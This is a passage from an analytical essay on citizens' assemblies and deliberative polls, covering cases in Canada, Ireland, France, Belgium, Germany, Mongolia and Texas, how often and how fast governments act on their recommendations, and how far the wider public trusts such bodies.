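Agreement within these assemblies was a poor guide to public opinion. In British Columbia, 95% of the members who voted supported the reform, compared with 57.7% of the public. In Ontario, the figures were 92% and 37%. The gap fits Lafont's point that members stop thinking like the public once they have deliberated. An assembly can therefore do its job well and still leave most of the work of persuading the public to be done. The British Columbia reform might have passed if the government, which set the threshold without the assembly's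 involvement, had required only an ordinary majority.

### Ireland's successes and defeats

The Irish Constitution can change only by referendum, so any amendment an assembly proposes needs voters' approval. In March 2011 two parties, Fine Gael and Labour, formed a coalition and promised a constitutional convention with same-sex marriage on its agenda. The convention opened in December 2012. It had a chair, 33 politicians and 66 citizens, whom a polling company had recruited to match the population. In April 2013, 79% of the members backed same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum in May 2015.

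That result made the convention famous, but it discussed ten subjects and only three of its proposals reached a referendum. On the day same-sex marriage was approved, 73% of voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates. The convention had supported a lower age by only 50% to 47%. In October 2018, 65% of voters agreed to remove the offence of blasphemy from the constitution, about five years after the convention had recommended doing so.

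In May 2016 the next government promised a citizens' assembly, this time with 99 citizens, a judge as chair and no politicians. It first met that October and spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment, which gave a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman and so banned nearly all abortions. By April 2017, 87% of members had voted against keeping the amendment as it stood, and 64% had voted to allow abortion for any reason, though most of them favoured a time limit. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations that autumn and proposed a limit of 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted to repeal the amendment, and parliament passed a law with the 12-week limit that December.

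The assembly and the public agreed much more in Ireland than in Canada. One plausible reason is that Irish voters had argued about abortion for decades, while few Canadians had ever compared electoral systems. If familiarity explains the difference, an assembly on who should control advanced AI would resemble Canada's, because its members would learn a great deal that the public would not.

A later Irish assembly went less well. Parliament set it up in July 2019 to consider gender equality. It began in January 2020, moved online during the pandemic and finished voting in April 2021, with 45 recommendations. Three concerned the constitution. Members wanted it to mention gender equality and non-discrimination explicitly and to protect families not based on marriage. They also wanted to replace an article about women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures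 to support care.

The government dropped the equality proposal, reworded the other two and waited almost three years to hold referendums on them. The care amendment committed the state only to "strive" to support care within families, and the family amendment referred to "durable relationships", a phrase whose legal meaning opponents questioned. In March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment. We can't know whether the assembly's own version would have done better, because it was never put to a vote.

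Voters had by then watched their governments use such bodies for more than a decade, and this did not save either proposal. Counting the British Columbia plan once, eight proposals from the Canadian and Irish bodies have gone to a referendum and three have passed. (How far people outside an assembly trust it is a separate question, which surveys can answer better than referendums.)

### Two French conventions

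President Emmanuel Macron promised a citizens' convention on climate in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had begun over a fuel tax. The convention had to find socially just ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, a much more specific task than most assemblies have. Its 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron had said he would submit the proposals "without a filter" to parliament or a referendum, or enact them directly as regulations. A week after the members finished, he accepted 146 and rejected three, including a 4% tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

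Accounts differ on how many of the 146 proposals the government adopted. In spring 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre judged that the government was adopting only about a tenth of them unchanged. Ministers said they were acting on roughly three-quarters, in whole or in part. The two counts differ by almost 100 proposals, nearly all of which the government had taken up in a weaker form. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the climate law Parliament passed in August 2021 ended them only where it takes less than two and a half. The ministers' method treats that proposal as enacted, while Reporterre's treats it as diluted. At their last session, in February 2021, the convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

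Even a president who supports an assembly may be unable to keep his promises to it. Macron also tried to hold the referendum he had promised on adding environmental protection to the first article of the constitution, but the two houses of parliament first had to agree on a text. They did not, and the government gave up in July 2021.

In September 2022 Macron announced a second convention, on the end of life. It had 184 members and sat for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023. About 76% of those who voted wanted to legalise some form of assisted dying. Macron promised a bill by the end of summer 2023, and his government presented one in April 2024. Two months later he dissolved the National Assembly, which ended debate on the bill, and a new parliament had to start again.

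The rest of the process took two more years. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected the text three times. A committee of both houses also failed to find a compromise. The National Assembly, which can make the final decision when the houses disagree, passed the law on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions. The Constitutional Council upheld it on 14 August, and according to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026), Macron said the ruling completed an exemplary democratic debate. He promulgated the law on 18 August. It still needs several implementing decrees, and 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for putting it into practice.

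The law covers adults with a serious and incurable illness at an advanced stage whose suffering is unbearable or resists treatment. According to 24matins, patients must normally take the lethal product themselves, and a doctor or nurse may administer it only to those who are physically unable to do so. Only a little over a quarter of the convention's members had preferred that arrangement, while the largest group, about 40%, wanted patients to choose between the two methods. Parliament therefore followed the convention on the main question but was more restrictive on the details. The convention's influence is hard to judge, because assisted dying was already a commitment of Macron's second term and polls had shown majority support for it for years.

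### Bodies with a permanent place

Every assembly described so far depended on a politician choosing to call it. Standing bodies are supposed to remove that step. The most complete example is in the German-speaking region of Belgium, which has about 80,000 inhabitants and its own parliament of 25 members. That parliament voted unanimously in February 2019 to create a permanent citizens' council, which started work in September. Its 24 members are drawn by lot from people who have already served on an assembly, and they sit for 18 months. They choose the topics for separate citizens' assemblies of 25 to 50 people, and afterwards check what the politicians have done in response. Parliament has to discuss each set of recommendations in public with the assembly's members and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

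*Citizens' assemblies worldwide* lists seven assemblies under this system, on care, inclusion in schools, housing, digital skills, the integration of immigrants, pupils' skills and the social life of older people. So the council has kept going through a pandemic and an election. But the region is tiny, which makes the model easier to run and to get to know. Seven assemblies of at most 50 people provide up to 350 seats, or about one for every 230 inhabitants. A country of 50 million would need almost 220,000 seats to match that ratio.

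Paris, a city of two million, has had a citizens' assembly since 2021. Its 100 members serve for about a year and can write a bill for the city council to vote on. In July 2024 the council adopted the first such bill, which contained 20 measures on homelessness. The members' text led to a binding decision quite quickly, which almost no national citizens' assembly has achieved. It helped that the city already had power over much of what the bill covered, and that the council's majority had set up the assembly.

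OECD's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* classifies other ways to make deliberation permanent. Some places involve citizens in the work of parliament. In the Brussels region, 45 people chosen by lottery can sit with 15 legislators on a temporary committee. Others have a standing advisory panel. Toronto had one for city planning, with about 30 residents serving two-year terms. In Oregon, a panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet, so that its work reaches voters just before they decide. In the Austrian state of Vorarlberg, 1,000 residents can demand a citizens' council by petition. Governments can also require deliberation before certain decisions, as Mongolia does for constitutional amendments.

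Vorarlberg's petition and Mongolia's rule matter most for a fast-moving technology, because neither requires anyone to persuade a minister that it is time to hold an assembly. A law could, for instance, require an assembly before a government licenses a new class of AI system. But parliament would have to pass that law first, and a future parliament could repeal it.

Standing bodies are becoming more common. OECD's *Innovative public participation* counts 41 permanent deliberative arrangements in 2023, up from 22 in 2020. Most are local or regional. (The 19 added in those years probably account for the lower total of 19 that the OECD gives elsewhere.)

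### Germany after the 2025 election

Germany has had more difficulty with a national programme. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised in its coalition agreement that the Bundestag, the federal parliament, would hold citizens' assemblies. The Bundestag voted for the first in May 2023, over the opposition of the centre-right CDU/CSU, and a staff unit in the parliament's administration organised it. The assembly's 160 members met from September 2023 to January 2024 to discuss food policy and made nine recommendations, the first of which was free lunches for all children in nurseries and schools.

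Then the coalition collapsed, and the CDU/CSU won the February 2025 election. Its agreement with the Social Democrats still promised to continue citizens' assemblies. But that summer the new Bundestag president, Julia Klöckner of the CDU, dissolved the staff unit. The decision became widely known only in November, according to *A terrible signal* (2025). The civil rights group Humanistische Union reports that the unit was closed because the governing parties could not agree on a topic for an assembly and Klöckner wanted to avoid any impression that assemblies diminished parliament. The unit could return if the Bundestag called another assembly.

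That has not happened, as far as the record shows. Wieczorek (2025), in *Bürgerräte 2025*, a review by the campaign group Mehr Demokratie and the University of Wuppertal, saw no new Bundestag assembly in prospect, though a parliamentary committee had resumed discussing the first one's recommendations. The opposition party Die Linke then proposed an assembly on equal living conditions nationwide. Hausding (2026), in *Einberufung eines Bürgerrates zu gleichwertigen Lebensverhältnissen*, announced that the Bundestag would take up the motion on 8 October 2026.

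The German programme did not outlast the majority that created it, despite a written promise from its successors. MacAskill and John's worry about weak institutions applies here. The administrative unit had no law of its own, and one official could close it. The Belgian council rests on a law that every party in the regional parliament supported. That difference probably matters more than whether people call the body permanent, but this is a guess from only two cases.

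Citizens' assemblies in Germany look healthier outside the Bundestag. Wieczorek counts 41 local and seven state-level processes that began in 2025, a record for the state level. Lower Saxony's state law now provides for a permanent climate council, partly chosen by lottery. In January 2025, Baden-Württemberg's parliament passed a school reform after a citizens' forum had discussed its main points. A country can therefore keep its facilitators and practical knowledge even when the national body disappears.

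Funding is a weak point even there. A local assembly costs tens of thousands of euros, and two German municipalities that were pleased with theirs told the reviewers they could not afford another in 2026. Wieczorek adds that grants for experiments are getting harder to obtain because, with over 400 cases on record, assemblies no longer count as experimental. This is a problem for people who hope to build institutions through pilot projects, since a funder who will pay for the first assembly may not pay for later ones.

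### Assemblies for the whole world

The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis is the closest precedent for the worldwide body that Landemore wants for AI. Campaigners and researchers organised it without a mandate from any government or the United Nations. A computer picked 100 places on the map, giving densely populated areas a better chance, and a local organisation near each one found several candidates. A second lottery chose 100 members from 49 countries. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, from October to December. They had interpreters, and local hosts helped those who had no computer or had never used one.

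The members presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, before they had finished meeting. No delegation had agreed beforehand to respond to it, and it had no visible effect on what governments negotiated there. The assembly showed that people from very different places, some of whom could not read, can deliberate together online, but not whether governments would listen to them.

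Its successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly, deals with climate change and food systems, and a third global assembly has worked on protecting the ocean. Brazil supported the Global Citizens' Assembly as host of the 2025 UN climate conference, which brought the assembly closer to the negotiations than the first one had been. Even with the host's support, none of the nearly 200 governments has to act on the assembly's recommendations.

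### How often authorities act on recommendations

A handful of well-known cases cannot give a success rate. The OECD's 2020 study covers more, with information on implementation for 55 of its 282 cases from member countries. In 76% of the 55, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. In 36% they had carried out all of them, and in 11% none. (Landemore's 81%, also for 55 cases, is the share in which authorities accepted at least half.) The OECD results are much better than those of the French climate convention or the German food assembly.

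There is no information on 227 of the 282 cases. The true share of cases in which authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations could therefore be anywhere from 15%, if they did so in none of the 227, to 95%, if they did so in all of them. An authority that has acted on its citizens' recommendations has more reason to keep a record and show it to researchers than one that has ignored them. If authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 30% of the missing cases, the overall rate would be 39%, about half the published one.

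The OECD's study used a favourable sample, because it included only processes whose decision-makers had agreed to respond to the recommendations and act on them. That rule would exclude the 2021 Global Assembly and most of the assemblies that campaigners organise on their own. Chwalisz, who worked on the study, notes that many authorities in it held more than one process, and she takes this as a sign that they found the recommendations useful. She may be right, but counting each process also gives satisfied authorities more weight in the sample than a council that tried an assembly once and regretted it.

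A later OECD update gives a lower figure. According to the summary *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?*, authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in about two-thirds of cases. Accepting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out, as the 146 French proposals show.

The OECD has better evidence on whether authorities reply at all. Among 103 cases with data, officials discussed the final recommendations with members in person in 66%, and answered publicly through the media or government channels in 42%. In 24% they also wrote to members or contacted them directly about the response. So members usually get a hearing, but what happens after that is much less certain. In Curato (2022), *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave*, a collection of commentaries on the OECD's work, Lucy Parry argues that researchers should learn more from the failures.

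### Where the years went

The table divides each assembly's history into months. Each history starts when a party or leader able to call the assembly publicly promised it, and ends with the referendum or law that settled its main proposal. For the two Irish bodies that dealt with many subjects, the table counts meetings only up to the vote on the subject shown.

| Assembly | Promise to first meeting | First meeting to final vote | Final vote to decision | Total | Decision |
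|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, voting system | 32 | 9 | 7 | 48 | Failed in referendum, 2005 |
| Ontario, voting system | 22 | 7 | 6 | 35 | Failed in referendum, 2007 |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage | 21 | 4 | 25 | 50 | Passed in referendum, 2015 |
| Ireland, abortion | 5 | 6 | 13 | 24 | Passed in referendum, 2018 |
| Ireland, gender equality | 6 | 15 | 35 | 56 | Failed in referendums, 2024 |
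| France, climate | 6 | 8 | 14 | 28 | Weakened version in law, 2021 |
| France, end of life | 3 | 4 | 40 | 47 | Law, 2026 |
| Germany, food | 22 | 4 | none yet | – | No law on its main proposal |

The seven assemblies that reached a decision took 41 months on average. Winning a mandate and preparing took 14 of those months, the meetings took 8, and getting from the recommendations to a decision took 20. Most of the 8 months fell between meeting weekends. The OECD found that full citizens' assemblies averaged about 19 days of meetings spread over 47 weeks.

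This is fairly strong evidence that deliberation is not what makes these institutions slow. If AI had let all seven finish their discussions in an afternoon, the average would have fallen only from 41 months to about 34. The rest went on coalition talks, legislation, a dissolved parliament, a hostile Senate and waiting for referendum dates that suited the government. A better adviser would not obviously have shortened any of these delays.

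The first stage has become much quicker in some places. The three oldest assemblies in the table first met after 21 to 32 months, and the four most recent Irish and French ones after three to six. Experience may explain part of this, since Ireland had a model to copy by 2016 and France had one by 2022. But Macron could also call a convention without the parliamentary vote that the German coalition needed. Germany took 22 months, even though it had already held many assemblies. The OECD says that recruitment, preparation and meetings together usually take six or seven months across all the types of process it studied, including juries that last a few days. About half of the processes needed at least 12 weeks to prepare. Emergency formats and AI tools might reduce the time further, but these steps are already the shorter part of the total.

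The last stage has not improved in the same way. It was shortest in the two Canadian provinces, which had set their referendum dates in advance, and longest for the French law on assisted dying. Advance commitments seem to shorten this stage, and a government that names a date at the start loses only the chance to delay. But the Canadian dates did not give the public enough time to catch up with the assembly members, and both proposals lost.

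Taking the shortest time from each column gives 13 months. No assembly in the table has come close to that, but nothing in the record rules it out for a government that wanted an answer and was willing to be bound by it. A more realistic range for one contested decision is two to five years. A standing body would save most of the first 14 months, so a country that already had one when a question about AI arose could expect to decide about a year sooner. That is a real advantage if the decisive period is short, but it is smaller than people who argue for building these institutions early tend to assume, because the longest stage would remain.

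All these figures make assemblies look somewhat better than they are. *Citizens' assemblies worldwide* lists nearly 70 national bodies, only five of which are in the table. Most of the others are little known outside their own countries, and many probably changed nothing. The averages also leave out any assembly whose main proposal nobody ever decided on, because it has no end date. German politicians promised the Bundestag's first assembly five years ago, and the assembly's members are still waiting for a decision on school lunches.

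## Whether ordinary people deliberate well

Assemblies publish their conclusions but usually not what each member thought beforehand, so they provide little evidence about whether the meetings improved anyone's judgement. Deliberative polls provide better evidence because organisers ask the same people the same questions before and after the discussion. Some polls also have a control group that answers the questions but gets no briefing material and attends no meetings.

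### How the comparison works

Opinions can shift between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a change in the news. Researchers therefore subtract the change in the control group from the change among participants. In a 2019 poll in the United States, for example, Democrats who took part rated Republicans at 19.5 on a 100-point warmth scale beforehand and 32.6 afterwards, a rise of 13.1 points. Among Democrats in the control group, the rating fell by 0.7, so the estimated effect of the event is 13.8 points.

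Subtracting the control group's results from the participants' results removes only what affects both groups alike. Participants give up a weekend while controls only fill in forms, so the two groups may contain different kinds of people, who might have reacted differently to the same arguments.

Participants answer in private, and moderators never ask for a show of hands, so nobody has to defend a change of mind in front of the group. The researchers measure the effect of the whole weekend, which makes it hard to tell whether the reading, the experts or the conversation changed people's minds. When earlier polls separated these parts, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, according to *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). Fishkin's explanation is that discussion gives people arguments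 for and against a proposal as well as facts (quoted in Colorado Politics, 2026).

### America in One Room

The 2019 poll, called America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend shortly before the presidential primaries. All but three stayed to the end. Another 844 voters served as controls. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

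Fishkin and his co-authors focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, most Democrats with a view were on one side and most Republicans with a view on the other, and at least 15% of each party had chosen the most extreme score. The table gives some of the largest shifts.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every child a government-funded savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
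| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before they apply for legal status | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep DACA, which protects people brought to the country illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |

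The average Democrat and the average Republican ended up closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. The gap widened slightly on a few others, including the Green New Deal. Sometimes the gap narrowed even though both parties moved in the same direction. Democrats already opposed making undocumented immigrants leave and became more opposed, but Republicans shifted further toward opposing it.

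People who began at 0 or 10 could only move towards the middle, so some of them would probably have done so without discussion. Their shift was still significant on all 26 proposals after the researchers subtracted the change in the control group. Participants as a whole moved left on immigration and right on the economy, which is some evidence that the weekend did not simply push everyone towards the organisers' politics.

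### What remained a year later

Researchers surveyed both groups again after ten months and around the 2020 election. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 ten months later, a reversal of about 70% of the shift. On the economy, about 85% of the shift was reversed. Compared with the controls, deliberation appears to have had no lasting effect on participants' policy views.

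The warmer feelings towards the other party also faded. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper in favour of AI-assisted deliberation, cites this follow-up study for the claim that deliberation has persistent effects on partisan dislike, although the study found the opposite.

The participants' voting did differ from the controls' a year later, in October 2020, when participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points and controls by 4. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than controls, were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing, and kept learning general political facts in the months after the event.

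Much of the 24-point difference probably has other causes. The participants were more liberal and better educated than the controls from the start. They included about 3 points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans, which could explain around 8 points of Biden's larger lead. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that opinion changes during the weekend made a participant about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden. The weekend could also have influenced votes in other ways.

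Fishkin and his co-authors reply that fading does not matter for a consultation, which is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a government decides soon afterwards. But the seven assemblies in the previous section's table took an average of 20 months to get from recommendations to a decision. If their members' opinions faded as fast as those of the Dallas participants, many members would have gone back to their old views before the decision. Assembly members spend much longer on a single subject, so their opinions may last longer. It is also unclear whether the Dallas participants forgot the arguments or heard better ones during the campaign.

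### The Texas electricity polls

In the 1990s the Texas Public Utility Commission required electricity companies to consider their customers' preferences when planning future supply, but most customers had never thought about the subject. Town-hall meetings attracted mainly interest groups, and focus groups were too small to be representative. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies held deliberative polls instead, and 200 or more customers took part in most of these polls.

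Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, report that participants' scores on factual questions rose by 22% on average. The share willing to pay extra for wind or solar power rose from 52% to 84%. In Houston, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, the median customer offered nothing for renewable energy before deliberating and $6.50 a month afterwards. An offer on a questionnaire costs nothing, though, and many participants in the eight polls offered little.

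Many participants had arrived with unrealistic ideas of how much power renewables could supply and how cheaply. By the end, fewer people gave renewables the highest priority, but more wanted them in the mix, and participants also saw more merit in new fossil fuel plants. This looks like learning, because simply promoting renewables would probably not have lowered their priority.

The Texas Tribune (2013) describes the polls as the "renewable-energy epiphany" of Pat Wood, who chaired the commission. In 1999 the legislature required electricity suppliers to use a minimum amount of renewable power. By 2003, developers had added more than 1,000 megawatts of renewable power since the polls, according to *Listening to Customers* (2003), a report from the federal renewable energy laboratory, NREL. *What Texans want from their electric utility*, a 1999 conference paper, attributes nearly $200 million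 of projects to the companies' new understanding of their customers more than to any other factor.

That probably overstates the polls' influence. Governor George W. Bush was already urging his agency heads to pay attention to renewable energy in spring 1996, before the first poll opened on 31 May, and a federal tax credit was making wind power cheaper. The polls more likely gave officials confidence in a policy some of them already wanted.

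### Mongolia's constitutional polls

Mongolia first tried the method in its capital, Ulaanbaatar, in 2015, with support from The Asia Foundation. In 2017 it passed a law that requires a poll before certain constitutional amendments, and it held the first national poll that April. The statistical office selected 1,568 people at random and interviewed 1,515 of them. It invited 785 of these to Ulaanbaatar, and 669 attended the whole weekend. The combined response rate for the two stages was about 82%, compared with just under 10% in Texas, so self-selection could have had little effect on the Mongolian results.

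Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017), in *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*, report that support for a second chamber of parliament fell from 61% to 30% after deliberation. The share who thought it would supervise the first chamber effectively fell from 70% to 38%. Support for limiting presidents to a single six-year term fell from 61.5% to 41%, while support for letting the prime minister appoint and dismiss ministers rose from 57% to 73%.

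Parliament amended the constitution in November 2019. It kept a single chamber and gave the prime minister the new power. Most participants had not supported the single six-year term, but *Mongolia's Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms* (Odonkhuu, 2020) describes how parliament adopted it anyway. The best sign that the poll had influence is that the ruling party did not go ahead with having parliament and local councils choose the president, although it had enough seats to amend the constitution alone. Members of that party had been the idea's main supporters, but only a third of the participants backed it.

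A second poll, in February 2023, had nearly 800 participants. *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 82% of those with an opinion supported a larger parliament, and 71% supported electing some members by proportional representation. Parliament then grew from 76 seats to 126, with 48 filled by proportional representation. This is weaker evidence of influence, since politicians have their own reasons to want more seats.

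### Education, group pressure and biased briefings

Critics worry that educated and confident people dominate the discussion. Enríquez and colleagues warn that complex information may put people with less education or time at a disadvantage. Educated people were also more likely to attend America in One Room, where the share of people with no more than a high school education was 11 percentage points lower among participants than among controls.

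Self-selection seems to have skewed the sample less on opinions than on education. In the Texas polls, attendees and people who were only interviewed gave significantly different answers to 6% of the policy questions. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold, although samples of around 200 can miss small differences.

In Mongolia, 92.5% of participants agreed that members of their group had taken part about equally. In America in One Room, the participants whose later voting plans differed most from the researchers' predictions were moderates without a college degree, which suggests that less educated people were not mere bystanders. Neither finding rules out domination. People who hardly spoke may think that is normal, and less educated members may have moved most because they deferred to confident graduates. Recordings of the discussions would allow a better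 test, because researchers could measure how long each person spoke and check whether groups moved towards the views their graduates had held at the start.

Another worry is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization", which predicts that discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leans, because members hear more arguments for the favoured side and adjust their views to fit in with one another. Deliberative polls counter this with randomly mixed groups, balanced material and private answers. Fishkin and his co-authors point out that Democrats and Republicans converged, which is good evidence against the fear that they would drive each other apart.

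However, two parties can converge while the group as a whole becomes more extreme. If the two parties count equally, average support for DACA rose from 6.7 to 7.7 out of 10, so a group that already leaned in favour leaned further. Support for the $15 minimum wage fell from 5.8 to 4.5, crossing the midpoint. Sunstein's law would not predict this, so the law does not hold for every issue. A proper test would need the results for each of the roughly 40 small groups.

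The briefing material can also steer opinion. In *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, Odonkhuu (2017) objects that the ruling party picked the themes and appointed the council that ran the poll. He adds that some questions were leading, and that the briefing booklet spent five pages on a proposed state control organisation but only one or two on each of the other issues.

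Fishkin and Zandanshatar reply that two of the questions their critic quotes were not in the questionnaire and that he left out the balanced introduction to a third. They add that every proposal had a page with arguments for and against side by side, but they do not deny that one proposal got five pages. Both are defending their own work, since Fishkin invented the method and Zandanshatar, a member of parliament for the ruling party, proposed the law. Only 68% of participants agreed that their moderator had tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments.

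The eight Texas polls provide a more convincing reply. Of the 231 experts who answered questions, 141 appeared at only one poll and none appeared at all eight. Different committees prepared the briefings, yet Luskin and colleagues found remarkably similar changes of opinion. A few charismatic speakers therefore can't explain the results, though a bias common to all eight polls still could, for example if every committee left out the same option.

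### Software as the moderator

A hundred groups meeting at once need a hundred trained moderators, which limits the size of a deliberative poll. Stanford's online platform replaces them with software that moderates video discussions among about ten people. Organisers have used it in Japan, Hong Kong, Chile, Canada and the United States, with up to 1,000 people in 104 groups. The platform also saves the cost of travel and hotels. (Language models that draft statements for a group do a different job.)

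"Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?" describes the platform but does not compare its groups with human-moderated ones. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their human moderator had tried to influence the group. Software could probably match that, but it might be worse at detecting that someone has gone quiet after an insult, or that a group has misunderstood the question. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning participants to human or software moderators, then comparing what participants learned, who spoke and how opinions changed.

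Software can run more groups at once, but that does not make each discussion shorter. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should make information easier to get but should not try to speed up the process of understanding other people, because the changes of mind that make deliberation valuable take time. They offer no new data on how much time is needed. The first Texas poll ran from Friday to Sunday, and the other seven were shorter but had similar results. A somewhat shorter meeting may therefore lose little, though none of the Texas polls tested whether an hour would be enough.

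### Questions with no later answer

A change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement. The Texas participants did learn facts, which is an improvement in one respect, although they did worse on three factual questions afterwards. In America in One Room, the participants' votes also matched their policy views more closely than the controls' votes did, but a person can vote consistently with their views and still be wrong.

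Later events can sometimes show whether what participants learned was right. The Texas participants learned from experts that large-scale renewable power would be expensive and perhaps unreliable. That was a fair description of the 1990s, but Texas now generates more wind power than any other state. Deliberation helped the participants better understand what experts knew at the time, but it could not make them better forecasters than the experts. Experts disagree widely about the effects of transformative AI, so much would depend on how fairly the briefing presented their disagreement.

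Other questions about the long-term future are mostly about values. No later event will show how much people alive today should give up for those born in 2200, or how great a risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster medical progress. Researchers can still check whether participants understand the relevant facts, whether they can explain the other side's reasons, and whether separate groups reach similar conclusions after hearing from different experts. The eight Texas polls passed this last test, but that is only modest evidence because the participants had so much in common. All were customers of one region's electricity companies, polled over less than three years. Mongolia's polls are more relevant to long-term questions because constitutions can last for generations, but their participants were judging a system of government they already lived under.

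A more demanding test would put the same question about AI to random samples in several countries. In each country, AI developers would choose the experts and write the briefing for half of the groups, and their critics would do the same for the other half. If the two halves reached opposite conclusions, the choice of briefing team would have mattered more than the deliberation. The organisers should also survey everyone again a year later, because a group's view of what the living owe to future people is a poor basis for a lasting law if its members no longer hold it.

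## Whether the wider public trusts these bodies

An assembly's good judgement achieves little if the wider public rejects the result. Part of the case for starting early is that people come to trust such a body by watching it work, which takes years. Surveys of people who never took part can test that claim, but most research on mini-publics has studied the participants.

Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) report the broadest survey in *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*. In spring 2020 they asked about 14,000 people in 15 Western European countries whether it was a good idea to let randomly chosen citizens make decisions instead of politicians. The average answer was 4.3 on a scale from 0 (very bad idea) to 10 (very good idea). About 18% chose 0, and 6% chose 10.

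The question asks about a body with more power than nearly all real assemblies, which only advise. Pilet and colleagues worded it this way because they feared that people would approve of an advisory body simply because it seemed harmless. They note that other surveys found more support for advisory bodies. *Just advisory and maximally representative*, Goldberg's 2021 experiment, found a similar preference among non-participants.

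Support for assemblies was highest among people with little education, a low opinion of political elites and little confidence in their own understanding of politics. Those who felt least competent scored about 1.9 points higher on support than those who felt most competent. These are also the people least likely to accept an invitation to take part.

Americans may be more wary. For *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics*, Már and Gastil ran survey experiments in three US states and found that respondents were on average unsure about these bodies or leaned towards distrust. Trust was higher among younger people, poorer people and people of colour. An assembly on AI could not count on much goodwill at first in either place.

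### What the losing side will accept

People who get the decision they want usually think the process was fair, whatever kind of process it was, so researchers learn more from those who lose. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) ran an experiment with 1,309 Irish citizens in the winter of 2020–21. Each person gave an opinion on a plan to pay every adult €200 a week, funded by higher taxes, and then read an invented account in which the decision went against that opinion.

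The accounts differed at random. Parliament made the final decision in half of them, and voters decided by referendum in the rest. In some, a citizens' assembly had studied the plan first, and the final decision either followed or went against its recommendation. Respondents rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, each from 0 to 10. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

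| Final decision by | Citizens' assembly | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Across both ways of deciding, an assembly raised fairness by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58 points when its advice prevailed. When it was overruled, it raised fairness by 0.45 points and had no clear effect on acceptance. Most of the benefit was among people with little trust in politicians.

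A referendum did more than either, raising ratings of fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2. People who disliked the decision minded it less when they had voted themselves than when a hundred well-briefed citizens had advised parliament. This is consistent with Lafont's objection to deferring to such groups.

The study's design doesn't quite show that trust depends on governments following an assembly's advice. The final decision went against every respondent, so an assembly whose advice was followed had also recommended against the respondent, while an overruled one had taken the respondent's side. Someone who learns that a group of ordinary citizens studied the plan and rejected her view may become less sure of it. That could explain some of the extra acceptance, even if she doesn't care whether parliament listens to assemblies.

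Overruling the assembly did not make people angrier than holding no assembly. This may not hold everywhere, because a later paper by Germann cites a study by van Dijk and Lefevere in which ignoring an assembly's recommendations made the process seem less legitimate than if there had been no assembly. A government that doesn't intend to act on the advice can therefore expect a small gain at best.

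### Who is in the room

Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a second Irish experiment, with 1,308 people in late 2022, which varied the assembly's membership. The policy was the same, parliament always made the final decision, and both parliament and the assembly always went against the respondent's view. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised ratings of fairness and acceptance by the equivalent of 1.7 points out of 10, or about 60% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

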